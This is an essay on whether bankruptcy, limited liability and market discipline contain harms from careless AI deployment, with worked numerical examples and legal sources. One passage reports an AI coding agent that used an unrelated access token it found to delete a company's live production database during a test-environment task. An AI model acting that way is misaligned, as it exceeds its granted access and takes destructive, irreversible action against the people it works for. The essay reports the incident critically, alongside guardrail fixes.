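# When Firm Failure Does and Does Not Contain the Harms of Unsafe AI Deployment

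## The argument and the terms it needs

Market discipline is the pressure on a firm to act carefully because carelessness would cost it money. Some people expect this pressure to deal with careless users of artificial intelligence (AI). They think a company that deploys an unsafe AI system will lose customers, pay damages, go out of business and be replaced by a better-run competitor. How much regulation AI needs depends partly on whether they are right.

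The argument is a chain of four links, and it needs all of them:

1. Careless deployment causes a loss.
2. The loss falls on the firm that was careless.
3. The loss is large enough to force the firm out of business.
4. The firm's exit ends the harm and warns other firms.

In a hypothetical case, a small company sells clinics a service that reads patients' records and recommends drug doses. It rents its AI model from a model provider, a company whose model many other businesses rent or build on. The dosing company is the deployer (or adopter), the firm that uses the system in its own products or operations, whether or not it built the model. One business can be both, as Character.AI was when it trained its own models and ran a chatbot app on them. The clinics are the dosing company's customers. The patients are strangers to it, because they never agreed to anything with it and most have never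 heard of it.

Now the system starts recommending far too much of a blood thinner, and several patients suffer serious bleeding. The company loses money quickly, because clinics cancel and engineers spend weeks on repairs. Such internal loss falls on the firm and its owners. The patients' injuries are external harm, which means loss that falls on people other than the firm, its owners and those who freely contracted with it. The clinics sit somewhere between. They may lose money too, but they chose the product, and they could have asked for test results or a promise of compensation. (The line blurs with consumers, who click through an app's terms without bargaining over anything.)

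Courts can turn external harm into internal loss. If the company pays court-ordered damages to a patient, the cost of the injury moves from the patient to the company. Much of the argument depends on this transfer, which fails if the patient never learns what caused the bleeding, cannot prove it, or wins against a company that has no money.

People who expect a firm's failure to "contain" the harm may also mean different things by that word. Some mean deterrence, in which managers foresee ruin and test the system properly before they sell it. Others mean that the faulty system is shut down and injures nobody else, that the people already hurt are compensated, or that the trouble does not spread to other firms. A bankruptcy can achieve one of these without the others. Deterrence has to work before anything goes wrong, so it has not worked on a firm that fails over an unsafe product, though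 the failure may still frighten the firm's rivals. Compensation fits worst with the rest of the argument, because the further the damages exceed what the company owns, the more surely it fails and the smaller the share of the damages it can pay.

### Limited liability

The owners of the dosing company will not make up the difference. Limited liability is the rule that shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's remaining debts. In Delaware, where many American businesses register, the Delaware Code's *Liability to third parties* (2023) extends the same protection to the members and managers of limited liability companies, for debts "in contract, tort or otherwise". Tort is the branch of law that deals with injuries and other civil wrongs. The protection covers only debts that members and managers would owe "solely" because of their position, so a manager can still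 be liable for a wrong they personally commit.

In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, Hansmann and Kraakman described limited liability for torts as the prevailing rule in the United States and elsewhere for more than a century. They also reported the conventional beliefs that the rule encourages companies to take excessive risks and that this must be accepted for companies to raise capital efficiently.

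A company is judgment-proof when it has too few assets and too little insurance to pay the damages a court could award. A business with $10 million in assets can pay for a $1 million injury but not a $16 million one, so a firm that can pay for its everyday mistakes may still be judgment-proof against its worst ones.

### When the company cannot pay

Some insolvent companies simply close. Those that go to a US bankruptcy court usually use Chapter 7 or Chapter 11 of the federal bankruptcy statute. Businesses use Chapter 7, or liquidation, to wind themselves up. An outside trustee sells the company's assets and pays creditors from the proceeds, according to the U.S. Courts' *Chapter 7*. Chapter 11 is normally reorganisation, in which the company tries to survive. The existing managers usually stay in control and keep the business running while they draw up a plan for dealing with the old debts,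 and creditors whose rights the plan would cut vote on it, according to the U.S. Courts' *Chapter 11*.

So a deployer's AI system may still be running after the deployer has "gone bankrupt". The dosing service could keep advising clinics throughout a Chapter 11 case and afterwards. Market exit, a narrower event than bankruptcy, is a firm's disappearance as a going business through closure, liquidation or sale in distress.

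Whichever chapter the company chooses, an automatic stay halts most lawsuits against it on the day it files. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 362*, the stay also halts the enforcement of earlier judgments and any other attempt to collect a debt from before the filing. A patient halfway through a trial against the company generally has to put the case aside and file a claim in the bankruptcy instead. According to the legislative notes printed beside the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 361*, the stay is meant to prevent a race in which the fastest creditors take the company's assets and leave nothing for the slower ones.

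The stay has limits that matter for safety. Prosecutors may continue criminal cases, and a regulator may still seek and enforce an order to switch off the dosing system, although it may not collect a money judgment. The stay also ordinarily protects only the company that filed, so a patient can usually pursue a claim against the clinic or the model provider.

### Who gets paid

Suppose the dosing company liquidates, and the trustee sells everything it owns for $10 million. Of this, $8 million comes from software, equipment and customers' unpaid bills, which the company had pledged to a bank as collateral for a loan. The company owes the bank $9 million, its suppliers $3 million, and $400,000 in recent wages and taxes. The bankruptcy costs $600,000 to run. The patients have proved $16 million in damages for their injuries, and a court has also awarded them $5 million in punitive damages, which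 punish a wrongdoer rather than compensate for a loss. The company has no insurance for any of this.

The bank is paid first because it is a secured creditor, which means it has a claim on particular assets. It takes the $8 million that those assets fetched. Van de Biezenbos writes in *A Sea Change in Creditor Priorities* that secured creditors get the full value of their security even if nothing remains for the others. The bank is still owed $1 million, and for that amount it is an unsecured creditor, with no claim on a particular asset. Most injured people are also unsecured creditors.

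The unsecured creditors are also ranked. The U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 507* lists ten kinds of claim that are paid before the rest, including the costs of the case, recent wages up to a cap and many taxes. Only one covers bodily injury, and it is limited to the victims of drunk or drugged drivers and boaters. Someone who bled because of bad dosing advice therefore has the same rank as the suppliers. After the trustee has paid the costs, wages and taxes, $1 million remains for $20 million of ordinary unsecured claims. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 726*, creditors of equal rank share in proportion to what the company owes them, so each gets five cents on the dollar. Fines and punitive damages rank below them, and the owners come last.

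| Claimant | Claim ($ million) | Payment ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 9.0 | 8.05 | 89% |
| Costs of the case | 0.6 | 0.6 | 100% |
| Wages and taxes | 0.4 | 0.4 | 100% |
| Suppliers | 3.0 | 0.15 | 5% |
| Patients, for their injuries | 16.0 | 0.8 | 5% |
| Patients, punitive damages | 5.0 | 0 | 0% |
| Shareholders | whatever is left | 0 | n/a |

The patients are left with $15.2 million in uncompensated injuries. The bank, which could study the company's accounts and set its terms before lending, recovers nearly 90% of its money.

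Rank accounts for some of the patients' shortfall. If the bank had taken no collateral, the trustee would have divided $9 million among $28 million of claims, and the patients would have received about $5.1 million. If the law had placed them ahead of both the bank and the suppliers, they would have received the whole $9 million. No ranking could have paid the remaining $7 million of their claims, because the company never had it. Changing the order of payment and ensuring beforehand that a firm has enough assets or insurance are therefore separate remedies.

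Owners cannot protect a company's money by transferring it out the week before the company files for bankruptcy. According to the U.S. Courts guide, a trustee can generally undo transfers made in the previous 90 days, or in the previous year if the money went to insiders such as directors, and state law often allows older transfers to be undone. Owners can usually keep ordinary dividends from earlier, profitable years.

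### The sale and the discharge

A rival may want to buy the dosing software after the company fails, but would pay less if patients could sue the new owner for the old owner's mistakes. US law addresses this with the free-and-clear sale, a court-approved sale of a bankrupt firm's assets that leaves most claims with the old company. The U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 363* allows such a sale if any one of five conditions holds, for example if the claim holder consents or a court could make the holder accept money instead. A bank with a lien on the software may also bid the debt it is owed instead of cash, and so come to own the AI system.

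Which claims the buyer escapes depends on how judges read the phrase "interest in property". Lin (2014), in *Does the “Free and Clear” Language in an Order Approving a Sale*, found that most courts count an injury claim against the buyer as such an interest, so the sale extinguishes it. A minority limit the phrase to rights attached to the asset itself, such as a mortgage, and let the injured person sue the buyer. The law firm Troutman (2023) also reported that most, but not all, courts take the broader view. Even those courts generally will not bind people who had no notice of the bankruptcy. That exception could matter a good deal for patients whose injuries come to light years later.

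Even outside bankruptcy, a company that buys another's assets does not normally take on the seller's liabilities. The bankruptcy order protects the buyer mainly by removing exceptions to this rule, such as the one for a buyer that is a mere continuation of the seller. If the buyer keeps running the faulty software, it is still responsible for the new injuries.

Buccola and Macey argue in *Claim Durability and Bankruptcy's Tort Problem* that paying lenders before injured people encourages firms to rely on secured debt and to give less weight to the interests of those they might harm. Many academics want to give injured people first priority, but this proposal had led to no legislation when the article appeared. Buccola and Macey would have judges let injury claims follow the assets to the buyer unless the parties agree otherwise. Buyers would then offer less for a business that had injured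 people, and the lender would receive less from the sale.

A company that reorganises instead of liquidating can get a discharge, which ends a debtor's legal duty to pay old claims. The U.S. Courts' *Discharge in Bankruptcy* describes it as a permanent order against any attempt to collect. Once a judge confirms a reorganisation plan, the company no longer owes most of its earlier debts, only what the plan provides for. A liquidated company gets no discharge because, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI), it has no reason to continue existing. The patients therefore keep a valid claim for $15.2 million, but the company has nothing left to pay it with.

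Other countries may rank creditors, protect buyers and release old debts differently, so the same failure could leave injured people better or worse off elsewhere.

### Three positions and five questions

One position is that when careless firms fail, others learn to take care, because customers, investors and courts make careless deployers bear enough of the loss. A second is that firms that can go bankrupt take too little care, because their owners have nothing more to lose once the company's assets are gone. The economist Steven Shavell modeled this formally in 1986. A third is that the failure of individual firms is no safeguard when many firms share one model, because a fault in the model can cause correlated failure, meaning losses at many firms at once from a common cause.

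Five questions divide them:

- When a firm's carelessness hurts other people, how much of the loss comes back to the firm through its sales, its share price or the damages it pays?
- Does limited liability make firms more harmful in practice, or only in theory?
- What happens to the product, and to the people it injured, after the firm behind it fails?
- Do firms that use the same model fail together?
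- Can insurance replace the assets that a firm lacks?

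## The case that failure disciplines careless adopters

In its strongest form, the first position holds that a deployer whose AI system makes expensive mistakes will have higher costs and unhappier customers than a competitor whose system works, so it will earn less and eventually be unable to pay its bills. This happens even if regulators do not understand the system and the managers never find out what they did wrong. Managers who foresee this will test a system before using it, and they will take customers from managers who do not. Part of the position's appeal is that this discipline does not require inspectors with technical knowledge, who are scarce in AI.

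Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, come close to this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect market forces to be the main reason companies keep people in control of AI: "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." Their next sentence calls for regulation as well. In an interview with the technology publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan again paired the two, calling safety "amenable to well-understood market and regulatory interventions". Most people who make the argument qualify it, and how much of it applies to a company like the dosing service depends on those qualifications.

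### Selection without foresight

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, explained how a market could weed out bad practices that nobody understands. He argued that managers facing an uncertain future cannot know which choice will make the most profit, as economists usually assumed they could, because each choice could turn out in many different ways. The market still sorts firms by their results: "those who realize positive profits are the survivors; those who suffer losses disappear." In one of his illustrations, thousands of travelers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has gasoline stations. Soon only the travelers on that road are still driving, though none of them chose it for the gasoline. Firms also copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, so a profitable habit can spread through an industry before the firms that lack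 it fail.

If testing AI systems is profitable, then firms that test should come to dominate, whether or not anyone knows that testing is the reason. But Alchian was writing about profit, and parts of the paper create difficulties for people who apply the argument to safety. Survivors only have to beat their actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf". If every company that sells dosing advice skips the same test, competition among them does not protect patients. Alchian also thought that greater uncertainty made profits more likely to go to the "venturesome and lucky" than to careful people who gather facts.

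Trial and error also requires that a firm can tell success from failure. A company that skips a safety check and then has no accidents for a year cannot tell whether it judged the risk well or got lucky. Long survival does not prove much either. Alchian borrowed an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair plays until its first winner loses the lead. After ten years, a hundred or so pairs would still be playing by luck alone.

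### Customers, regulators and lawsuits

Alchian's market rewards profit, so the argument also needs a reason why unsafe products should be unprofitable. Polinsky and Shavell (whose 1986 model supports the second position) gave one in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), which asks whether manufacturers should have to pay for injuries to their customers. They argued that many firms would make safe products without the threat of lawsuits, because "their sales may fall if their products harm consumers" and because safety regulations already cover drugs, food, cars and household appliances. Lawsuits are therefore useful only for the safety they add to that, and they are expensive. For every dollar that reaches an injured customer, the two sides spend more than a dollar on legal costs. Polinsky and Shavell concluded that for widely sold products, the costs of this liability probably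 exceed its benefits.

Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge limits to their conclusion. It is weaker for products that few people buy, since problems with those attract less attention from customers and regulators. It does not cover harm to people who are not customers. When an oil spill ruins a fishery, for example, the fishermen cannot punish the oil company by taking their business elsewhere, so Polinsky and Shavell think the case for liability is stronger there. They also say that their article is not an immediate call for judges or legislators to change anything.

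The dosing company meets neither condition, because it is a small specialist supplier and the people who bleed are not its customers. Even for cars and drugs, Polinsky and Shavell rely partly on regulators to discipline firms, so their article gives little support for leaving the job to markets alone.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, called the evidence for market discipline "surprisingly scant" and the confidence in market incentives "inexplicable". The evidence consisted partly of anecdotes about products whose sales fell after injuries. One example was the painkiller Tylenol, which lost most of its market share in 1982 after someone put cyanide in capsules on store shelves. Customers were reacting to frightening news about a poisoner, and they will not necessarily punish a company for carelessness that stays out of the news.

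Goldberg and Zipursky also objected that the article would abolish ordinary negligence suits over widely sold products along with the stricter modern rules. They objected that it treated the lack of proof that liability works as a reason to drop it, and they doubted that any body of law could pass that test. Their last objection was that it left out the principle that someone wrongfully injured should be able to hold the manufacturer to account, which would matter even if markets made products perfectly safe on average. Neither side had much evidence, beyond a handful of products, on whether lost sales are enough to make firms careful. Goldberg and Zipursky admitted that product liability law is expensive and in some ways unpredictable.

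### Settling it by contract

A business customer can walk away, but it can also set conditions before signing. The clinics could require the dosing company to show them its test results, carry insurance and promise to cover any claims from patients. Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, would let such contracts settle much of AI liability and would keep tort law narrow. Ball doubts that the threat of lawsuits makes companies much more careful, and regards it as a burden on ordinary business. One compromise Ball has suggested, which would need legislation, would shield companies from suits if they follow an industry standard.

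Contracts can help with some harm to outsiders, as the clinics' demand for insurance would, but Ball accepts that they do not cover catastrophes and may not cover some rarer injuries to bystanders. Critics reply that bystanders are the hard case. A patient who never agreed to anything has no contract to enforce, and if the law does not hold a negligent company liable, the patient pays for the injury. An industry standard written by the companies it protects may also be lax. Ball's proposal therefore works best when the injured party is a business with a lawyer.

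Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, would add auditors, insurers, investors and large purchasers to the list of people who can make carelessness expensive. They say outright that they do not think market forces alone can protect society. They use a standard formula for what a risky AI investment is worth to the firm making it:

risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λσ(X)

Here E(X) is the average return the firm expects, σ(X) measures how widely the return could vary, and λ is how much the firm dislikes that variation. Suppose a chain of clinics is choosing between two dosing services. The first should earn it $2 million a year, give or take $3 million, and the second $1.8 million, give or take $1 million. With λ at 0.2, the first is worth $1.4 million and the second $1.6 million, so the chain buys the steadier one. With λ at 0.05, the figures become $1.85 million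 and $1.75 million, so the chain buys the riskier one. Tomei and colleagues think λ drops during periods of AI hype, which is when many firms adopt AI.

They also note that E(X) counts only the firm's own returns unless someone deliberately adds the harm to others. A patient's injury affects the clinics' choice only to the extent that the clinics expect to pay for it.

### When people can see who caused the harm

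Narayanan and Kapoor are the most specific about when they expect market pressure to work. Their example of it working is self-driving cars. Waymo had a reputation for caution and became the leader in safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse safety results and lost its license, and its parent company decided to shut it down. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber sold it. They believe safety caused at least part of the difference in commercial success. But four companies are a small sample (the fourth is Tesla, whose fate they leave open), and a regulator, not customers, took away Cruise's license. Narayanan and Kapoor call the role of regulation "small but helpful", which seems an understatement, since every company in the business risked losing its license.

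Social media is the paper's example of a case where this discipline works poorly. People have blamed recommendation algorithms for many social problems, but researchers still disagree about what the algorithms cause, so no company suffers the immediate damage to its reputation that follows a car crash. Transport also had a century to develop safety standards. The paper expects some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. A hiring system that wrongly rejects some applicants looks more like social media, since rejected applicants rarely learn why.

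The historical examples Narayanan and Kapoor give are less encouraging than their prediction. Competition drove safety down for periods among garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators, mines and early airlines. Narayanan and Kapoor think this happened because companies could push the costs onto others, and because customers and workers had difficulty judging safety. They say the races stopped when regulation made the companies bear those costs. So they predict that markets will often make AI safe where the firm bears the cost of its accidents, with regulation filling the gaps, rather than wherever firms compete.

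They make one more exception, for a deployer so large that its eventual bankruptcy would be "little consolation". Their example is an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale. They consider such concentration a bigger problem than the accident.

### Three expensive mistakes

Knight Capital, one of the largest American stock-trading firms, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on August 1, 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found in 2013 that a technician installing new trading software had missed one of eight servers. Orders sent to that server triggered obsolete code, which kept buying and selling shares that no customer had asked for. The software was ordinary automation, not AI in the current sense, but Knight made the familiar mistake of putting a fast system into use without checking it properly or having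 an adequate way to stop it.

Knight's shareholders bore nearly all of the loss. The share price fell by about three-quarters in two days, and the investors who put in $400 million to rescue the firm took most of the ownership. Getco, a rival and one of the rescuers, merged with Knight in 2013. The SEC also fined the firm $12 million. The case fits the argument about as well as a real one can, since a careless firm bore the loss from its own mistake and disappeared as an independent business within a year.

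Zillow, the American property website, lost more money over a longer period. Its Zillow Offers business used pricing models to buy houses from their owners and resell them. In November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close the business, and its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that house prices had proved much harder to forecast than the company had expected. Zillow wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million for the third quarter, and the house-buying segment lost about $880 million over the year. Shareholders bore the losses, and about a quarter of the staff lost their jobs. Homeowners, if anything, did well, since some had sold to Zillow for more than their houses were worth. The losses ended Zillow's bad use of the algorithm without bankrupting the company, which survived on its website business.

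In both cases the loss stayed inside the firm mainly because the software was spending the firm's own money. Knight owned the bad trades and Zillow owned the overpriced houses, so they bore the losses without a customer having to notice the error or a court having to order compensation. A dosing system's mistakes, by contrast, harm patients, who are outside the firm.

The third case is more mixed. PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations and payments. On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted its live database in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* by Crane, the company's founder. The agent was Anysphere's Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine job in a test environment, it ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in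 an unrelated file and used it to send the deletion command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could delete anything.

Abdelwahab gave Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Someone who deleted a volume from Railway's website could undo the deletion within 48 hours, but a command sent directly by software, as the agent's was, took effect at once. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, while Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed but that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious.

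Crane gave no figure for the loss. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage. At first, PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old, so on Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the data, and by the following week PocketOS appeared to be running normally, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

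PocketOS and its customers bore most of this loss, and a small part fell on travelers who had probably never heard of PocketOS. Nobody went out of business. Within days, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to commands sent by software, which is a safety improvement and supports the first position. Anysphere shows no sign of having suffered. *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* (Dina, 2026) reported in June that SpaceX had signed a deal to buy the company for $60 billion, and Cursor (2026) announced on August 14 that the sale was complete. One customer's losses were never likely to change the price of a company that size, which makes it difficult to rely on such losses for discipline.

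### Whether exit removes the careless

Knight and Zillow are memorable because they lost so much so quickly. But they are little evidence of how often careless firms fail, which the selection argument depends on.

A firm's survival depends on its profit, which depends on many things besides the quality of its work. *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) studied American manufacturers of simple products such as concrete, ice and gasoline, for which a plant's technical efficiency could be measured separately from its prices. Profitable plants survived, but differences in demand mattered more to survival than differences in efficiency, so an inefficient plant with loyal customers could outlast a more efficient one. The study did not measure safety, but safety is probably less closely tied to profit than efficiency is, because efficiency saves money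 every day and safety may save it once in twenty years.

Suppose that 100 adopters each save $1 million a year by skipping checks on their AI systems, and that each has a 2% chance every year of an accident that ruins it. After ten years, about 82 of them would still be in business (0.98^10 ≈ 0.82), each having saved $10 million that it could have spent on lower prices or more salespeople. Accidents would take about 34 years to ruin half of them.

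Businesses also close for ordinary reasons. According to Census Bureau figures, roughly 8% of American firms with employees shut down in a typical year, well above the 2% risk from accidents. At that rate, 43 of 100 careful firms would remain after ten years, against 35 of 100 careless firms that faced both risks. The extra $1 million a year would erase this gap if it cut a careless firm's ordinary risk of closing from 8% to about 6%. About four in five of the careless firms that closed would have done so for reasons other than an accident, so a manager watching them close would have trouble drawing the right lesson.

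Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a blunter version of this point in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "Corner-cutting is often competitive," they write. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing's managers played down flaws in the 737 MAX's flight-control system, and two crashes killed 346 people. Both companies are still giants in competitive industries. The argument is about companies that build advanced AI, but it applies equally to those that use it.

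Yudkowsky and Soares say it is not obvious that a culture of cutting corners makes Volkswagen or Boeing less competitive. Both companies survived, but this claim is harder to accept. Volkswagen's scandal cost it more than €30 billion, and Boeing lost money every year from 2019 to 2024, although the pandemic and other troubles account for some of that. Two famous survivors also cannot show that cutting corners is profitable on average, just as Knight's case cannot show that it is not. They do show that a company can do enormous damage, some of it to people who were never its customers, and remain in business. Both were large enough to absorb losses several times larger than Knight could have survived.

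### The defender's reply

A defender of market discipline can fairly object that the example leaves out accidents too small to ruin a firm. Careless firms have these too, and as a result they give refunds, lose contracts and pay engineers to work weekends. If skipping the checks causes $1.2 million of such costs a year, it does not pay, even for a firm that never has a serious accident. Narayanan and Kapoor have this in mind when they predict that badly controlled AI will be too error-prone to be worth using.

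The 2% is also an assumption, and owners do not have to wait for ruin before they respond to it. A 2% yearly chance of losing a company worth $500 million costs its owners $10 million a year on average, ten times what they save. They should pay for the checks, and so should the owners of any company worth more than $50 million, if the checks remove the risk. The threshold moves with the probability:

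| Yearly chance of ruin | Careless firms that avoid ruin for ten years | Company value above which $1 million of checks pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% | $200 million |
| 2% | 82% | $50 million |
| 10% | 35% | $10 million |
| 20% | 11% | $5 million |

Finally, many firms can learn from one failure. Alchian expected firms to imitate success, and they can learn from a disaster in the same way. Railway changed its deletion rules after a single incident, and other trading firms could learn what had happened at Knight without losing $460 million themselves. On this view, the 8% closure rate matters less, because the failures people learn from are the spectacular ones.

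The reply that failure disciplines careless adopters works well for frequent errors. A dosing system that gives slightly wrong advice every week will annoy clinics and lose their business long before it kills anyone. The reply works much less well when a system performs smoothly for years and then fails badly. The firm has no small accidents to warn it, and the competitors that saved money on safety seem to be the ones worth imitating. Even firms that learn by imitating success, as Alchian describes, would copy the 82 firms that did well before they studied the 18 that failed.

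The table also has a limitation that the defender cannot fix by changing the probabilities, because the owners compare the cost of the checks only with the value of their own company. At a 2% chance of ruin, the owners of a $10 million company save $1 million a year by skipping the checks and risk an average loss of $200,000, whether the accident injures one patient or a thousand.

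## The case that firms able to go bankrupt take too little care

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) works out how much effort a company will put into avoiding an accident if the most it can lose in court is its assets.

Let x be the yearly cost of care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, H the harm an accident does, and A the company's assets. (Shavell used other letters.) The best choice for everyone together, victims and owners alike, is the one that minimizes

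x + p(x) · H

A company that must pay for every accident it causes, and that cares only about its average costs, will instead minimize

x + p(x) · min(A, H)

where min(A, H) is the smaller of the two amounts. If the company could pay for the whole accident, the formulas are identical, and self-interest leads it to the right amount of care. If it could not, it ignores the harm above A. Shavell gave the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the risk exactly like a risk of causing $30,000.

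Suppose a serious fault in the dosing system would do $100 million of harm to patients, and the company has $10 million in assets and no insurance. The chance of such a fault is 5% each year, and spending $1 million a year on testing would cut it to 1%.

| Yearly average, $ million | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of tests | 0 | 1.0 |
| Harm to patients | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Total cost to society | 5.0 | 2.0 |
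| Company's own loss from accidents | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Total cost to the company | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The tests prevent $4 million of harm a year and cost $1 million, so society should want them. But they save the company only $0.4 million, so the company skips them. Even careful, well-informed managers could make this choice, because the other $3.6 million of benefit would go to people outside the company.

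A richer company would decide differently, and how rich it has to be depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the accidents it causes even if it was careful. It will buy the tests once its average loss without them is as large as their cost plus its average loss with them:

0.05A = 1 + 0.01A, so A = $25 million

Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If the tests count as reasonable care, then buying them frees the company from liability altogether, and it compares their cost with everything it could expect to lose without them:

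0.05A = 1, so A = $20 million

A company with $22 million would therefore test its system under negligence but not under strict liability. Shavell proved the general version of this result. It depends on courts requiring the right tests and being able to tell whether the company did them.

Shavell also pointed out that negligence does not discourage companies from running a dangerous business, as long as they run it carefully. Suppose the dosing service is worth $1.2 million a year more than it costs to run, before counting the tests or the injuries, and the company keeps all of that as profit. Even with the tests, society loses $0.8 million a year from the service. Under strict liability, a company with $200 million in assets would close the service rather than bear that loss. Under negligence, it would pay for the tests, owe nothing to the patients it still injured, and make $0.2 million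 a year. The $10 million company would keep the service open without tests under either rule, making $0.7 million a year on average while society lost $3.8 million.

The size of the problem also depends on what counts as the firm's assets, A. Owners stand to lose the whole value of their company, including its future profits, so Shavell's problem may be milder for a promising AI startup than one would expect from its bank balance. The problem is worse, and market discipline weakest, for companies already close to failing. If a company has $10 million in assets and owes a bank $9 million, its owners have only $1 million of their own at stake, and they may reasonably gamble with it.

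### Damage control, insurance and overspending

In Shavell's model, care makes accidents less likely but does not make them smaller. Suppose that for $100,000 a year the dosing company could buy a monitor that shuts the system off after the first few suspicious bleeds, so that a fault does $20 million of harm instead of $100 million. At a 5% yearly risk, the monitor would save society $4 million a year on average, forty times its cost. The company would save nothing, because it would lose its $10 million either way. It would pay up to $400,000 a year for the tests, which make ruin less likely, but nothing for the monitor. Much of an AI deployer's safety work is damage control of this kind, such as keeping logs, watching for odd outputs and being able to switch the system off.

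A company in this position also has little reason to insure itself. A policy covering the full $100 million would cost the untested dosing company $5 million a year at a fair price, but only $0.5 million of that would cover losses the company would otherwise bear. The other nine-tenths would cover harm to patients that the company could not pay for. Shavell found that a company that cares only about its average outcome will never buy such a policy, and that a company that dislikes risk will buy one only if its assets exceed a certain level. Under a negligence rule, no one in his model buys insurance, because careful companies owe nothing, though he allowed that fear of a court's mistakes might change this. Governments can require insurance or a minimum level of assets, but Shavell noted in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) that such rules may shut out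 some small firms that ought to be in business.

*Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard, 1990) showed that a company that might go bankrupt can take too much care as well as too little, because victims cannot collect the money it spent on testing if an accident happens anyway. Shavell's model leaves this effect out by treating care as effort, which does not reduce the company's assets. Shavell mentioned the effect in a note and called it unimportant.

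A company that can go bankrupt may even spend too much on safety if its business is very accident-prone. Suppose a company with $90 million in assets has a 50% chance of doing $100 million of harm, and can cut the chance to 40% by spending $11 million. Society loses from this spending, because it prevents only $10 million of expected harm. But the company can expect to end up with $47.4 million if it spends the money (60% of $79 million) and $45 million if it doesn't (50% of $90 million), so it spends the money. Accidents become less likely, but the victims' average uncompensated loss rises from $5 million to $8.4 million, because the company has spent part of what it would have paid them.

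This overspending matters only when an accident is likely. If the dosing company spends $1 million on tests and then has a 1% chance of an accident, it shifts an average of $10,000 onto patients, and the assets at which it would start testing under strict liability fall from $25 million to $24.75 million. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest examined the conditions for overspending in more detail in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (2004). MacMinn's *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (2002) also reversed one of Shavell's results, finding that when care costs money, strict liability leads to more care than negligence does. That reversal does not occur in the dosing example, where the threshold under negligence is still $20 million. For a rare disaster at a small company, Shavell's original conclusion holds up well.

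### Making shareholders pay

Shavell ended his article with possible remedies. The threat of prison might deter managers whose company has nothing left to lose, although imprisonment is costly. Safety regulation governs the company's conduct directly, but the regulator has to know what to require. Another remedy is to extend liability to people who have money and some control over the company. Shareholders are the obvious candidates, but limited liability protects them.

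Easterbrook and Fischel's *Limited Liability and the Corporation* (1985) is the best-known economic defense of limited liability. Without it, they argue, shareholders could lose their houses over a company's debts, so they would have to watch its managers closely. They would also have to watch one another, because a rich shareholder would end up paying for the poor ones. Owning small stakes in many companies, which is how most people reduce their risk, would be dangerous. A share would also be worth less to a rich buyer than to a poor one, so its market price would reveal less about the company. Easterbrook and Fischel add that shareholders with limited liability still have good reason to supervise the company, since they gain or lose from whatever it does, while lenders "protected by the 'equity cushion'" are more likely to be ignorant.

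They accepted that limited liability encourages companies to take risks at the expense of strangers, who cannot charge for the danger as a bank can. They thought insurance would solve part of this problem, since managers would want it to avoid losing their jobs in a bankruptcy. They also noted that judges are more willing to "pierce the veil", or make shareholders pay, when the company is small and private or is a subsidiary.

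Hansmann and Kraakman replied in 1991 that most of these objections depend on the assumption that any one shareholder could owe the entire debt. They proposed making shareholders liable for torts in proportion to their holdings, while keeping limited liability for debts to banks, suppliers and others who can negotiate. If the dosing company did $100 million of harm and paid $10 million, a founder with 40% of the shares would owe $36 million, and an investor with a thousandth of 1% would owe $900. The amount each shareholder owed would not depend on how rich the others were. Because the owners would be responsible for the full $100 million, they would want the tests done.

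Shareholders might sell their shares as soon as they heard about the first injuries. Hansmann and Kraakman therefore propose holding liable whoever owned the shares when managers learned that claims were likely or when victims filed them, whichever came first.

Other scholars doubted that the courts could collect from shareholders. Grundfest, in *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability* (1992), argued that shares in dangerous companies would move to investors beyond the courts' reach, such as foreigners or shell companies with few assets. Ordinary investors could get much the same returns through contracts with those owners, without holding the shares. Alexander, in *Unlimited Shareholder Liability Through a Procedural Lens* (1992), pointed out that a court in one state often has no power over a shareholder living in another. Hansmann and Kraakman thought Grundfest had exaggerated how cheap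 and easy evasion would be.

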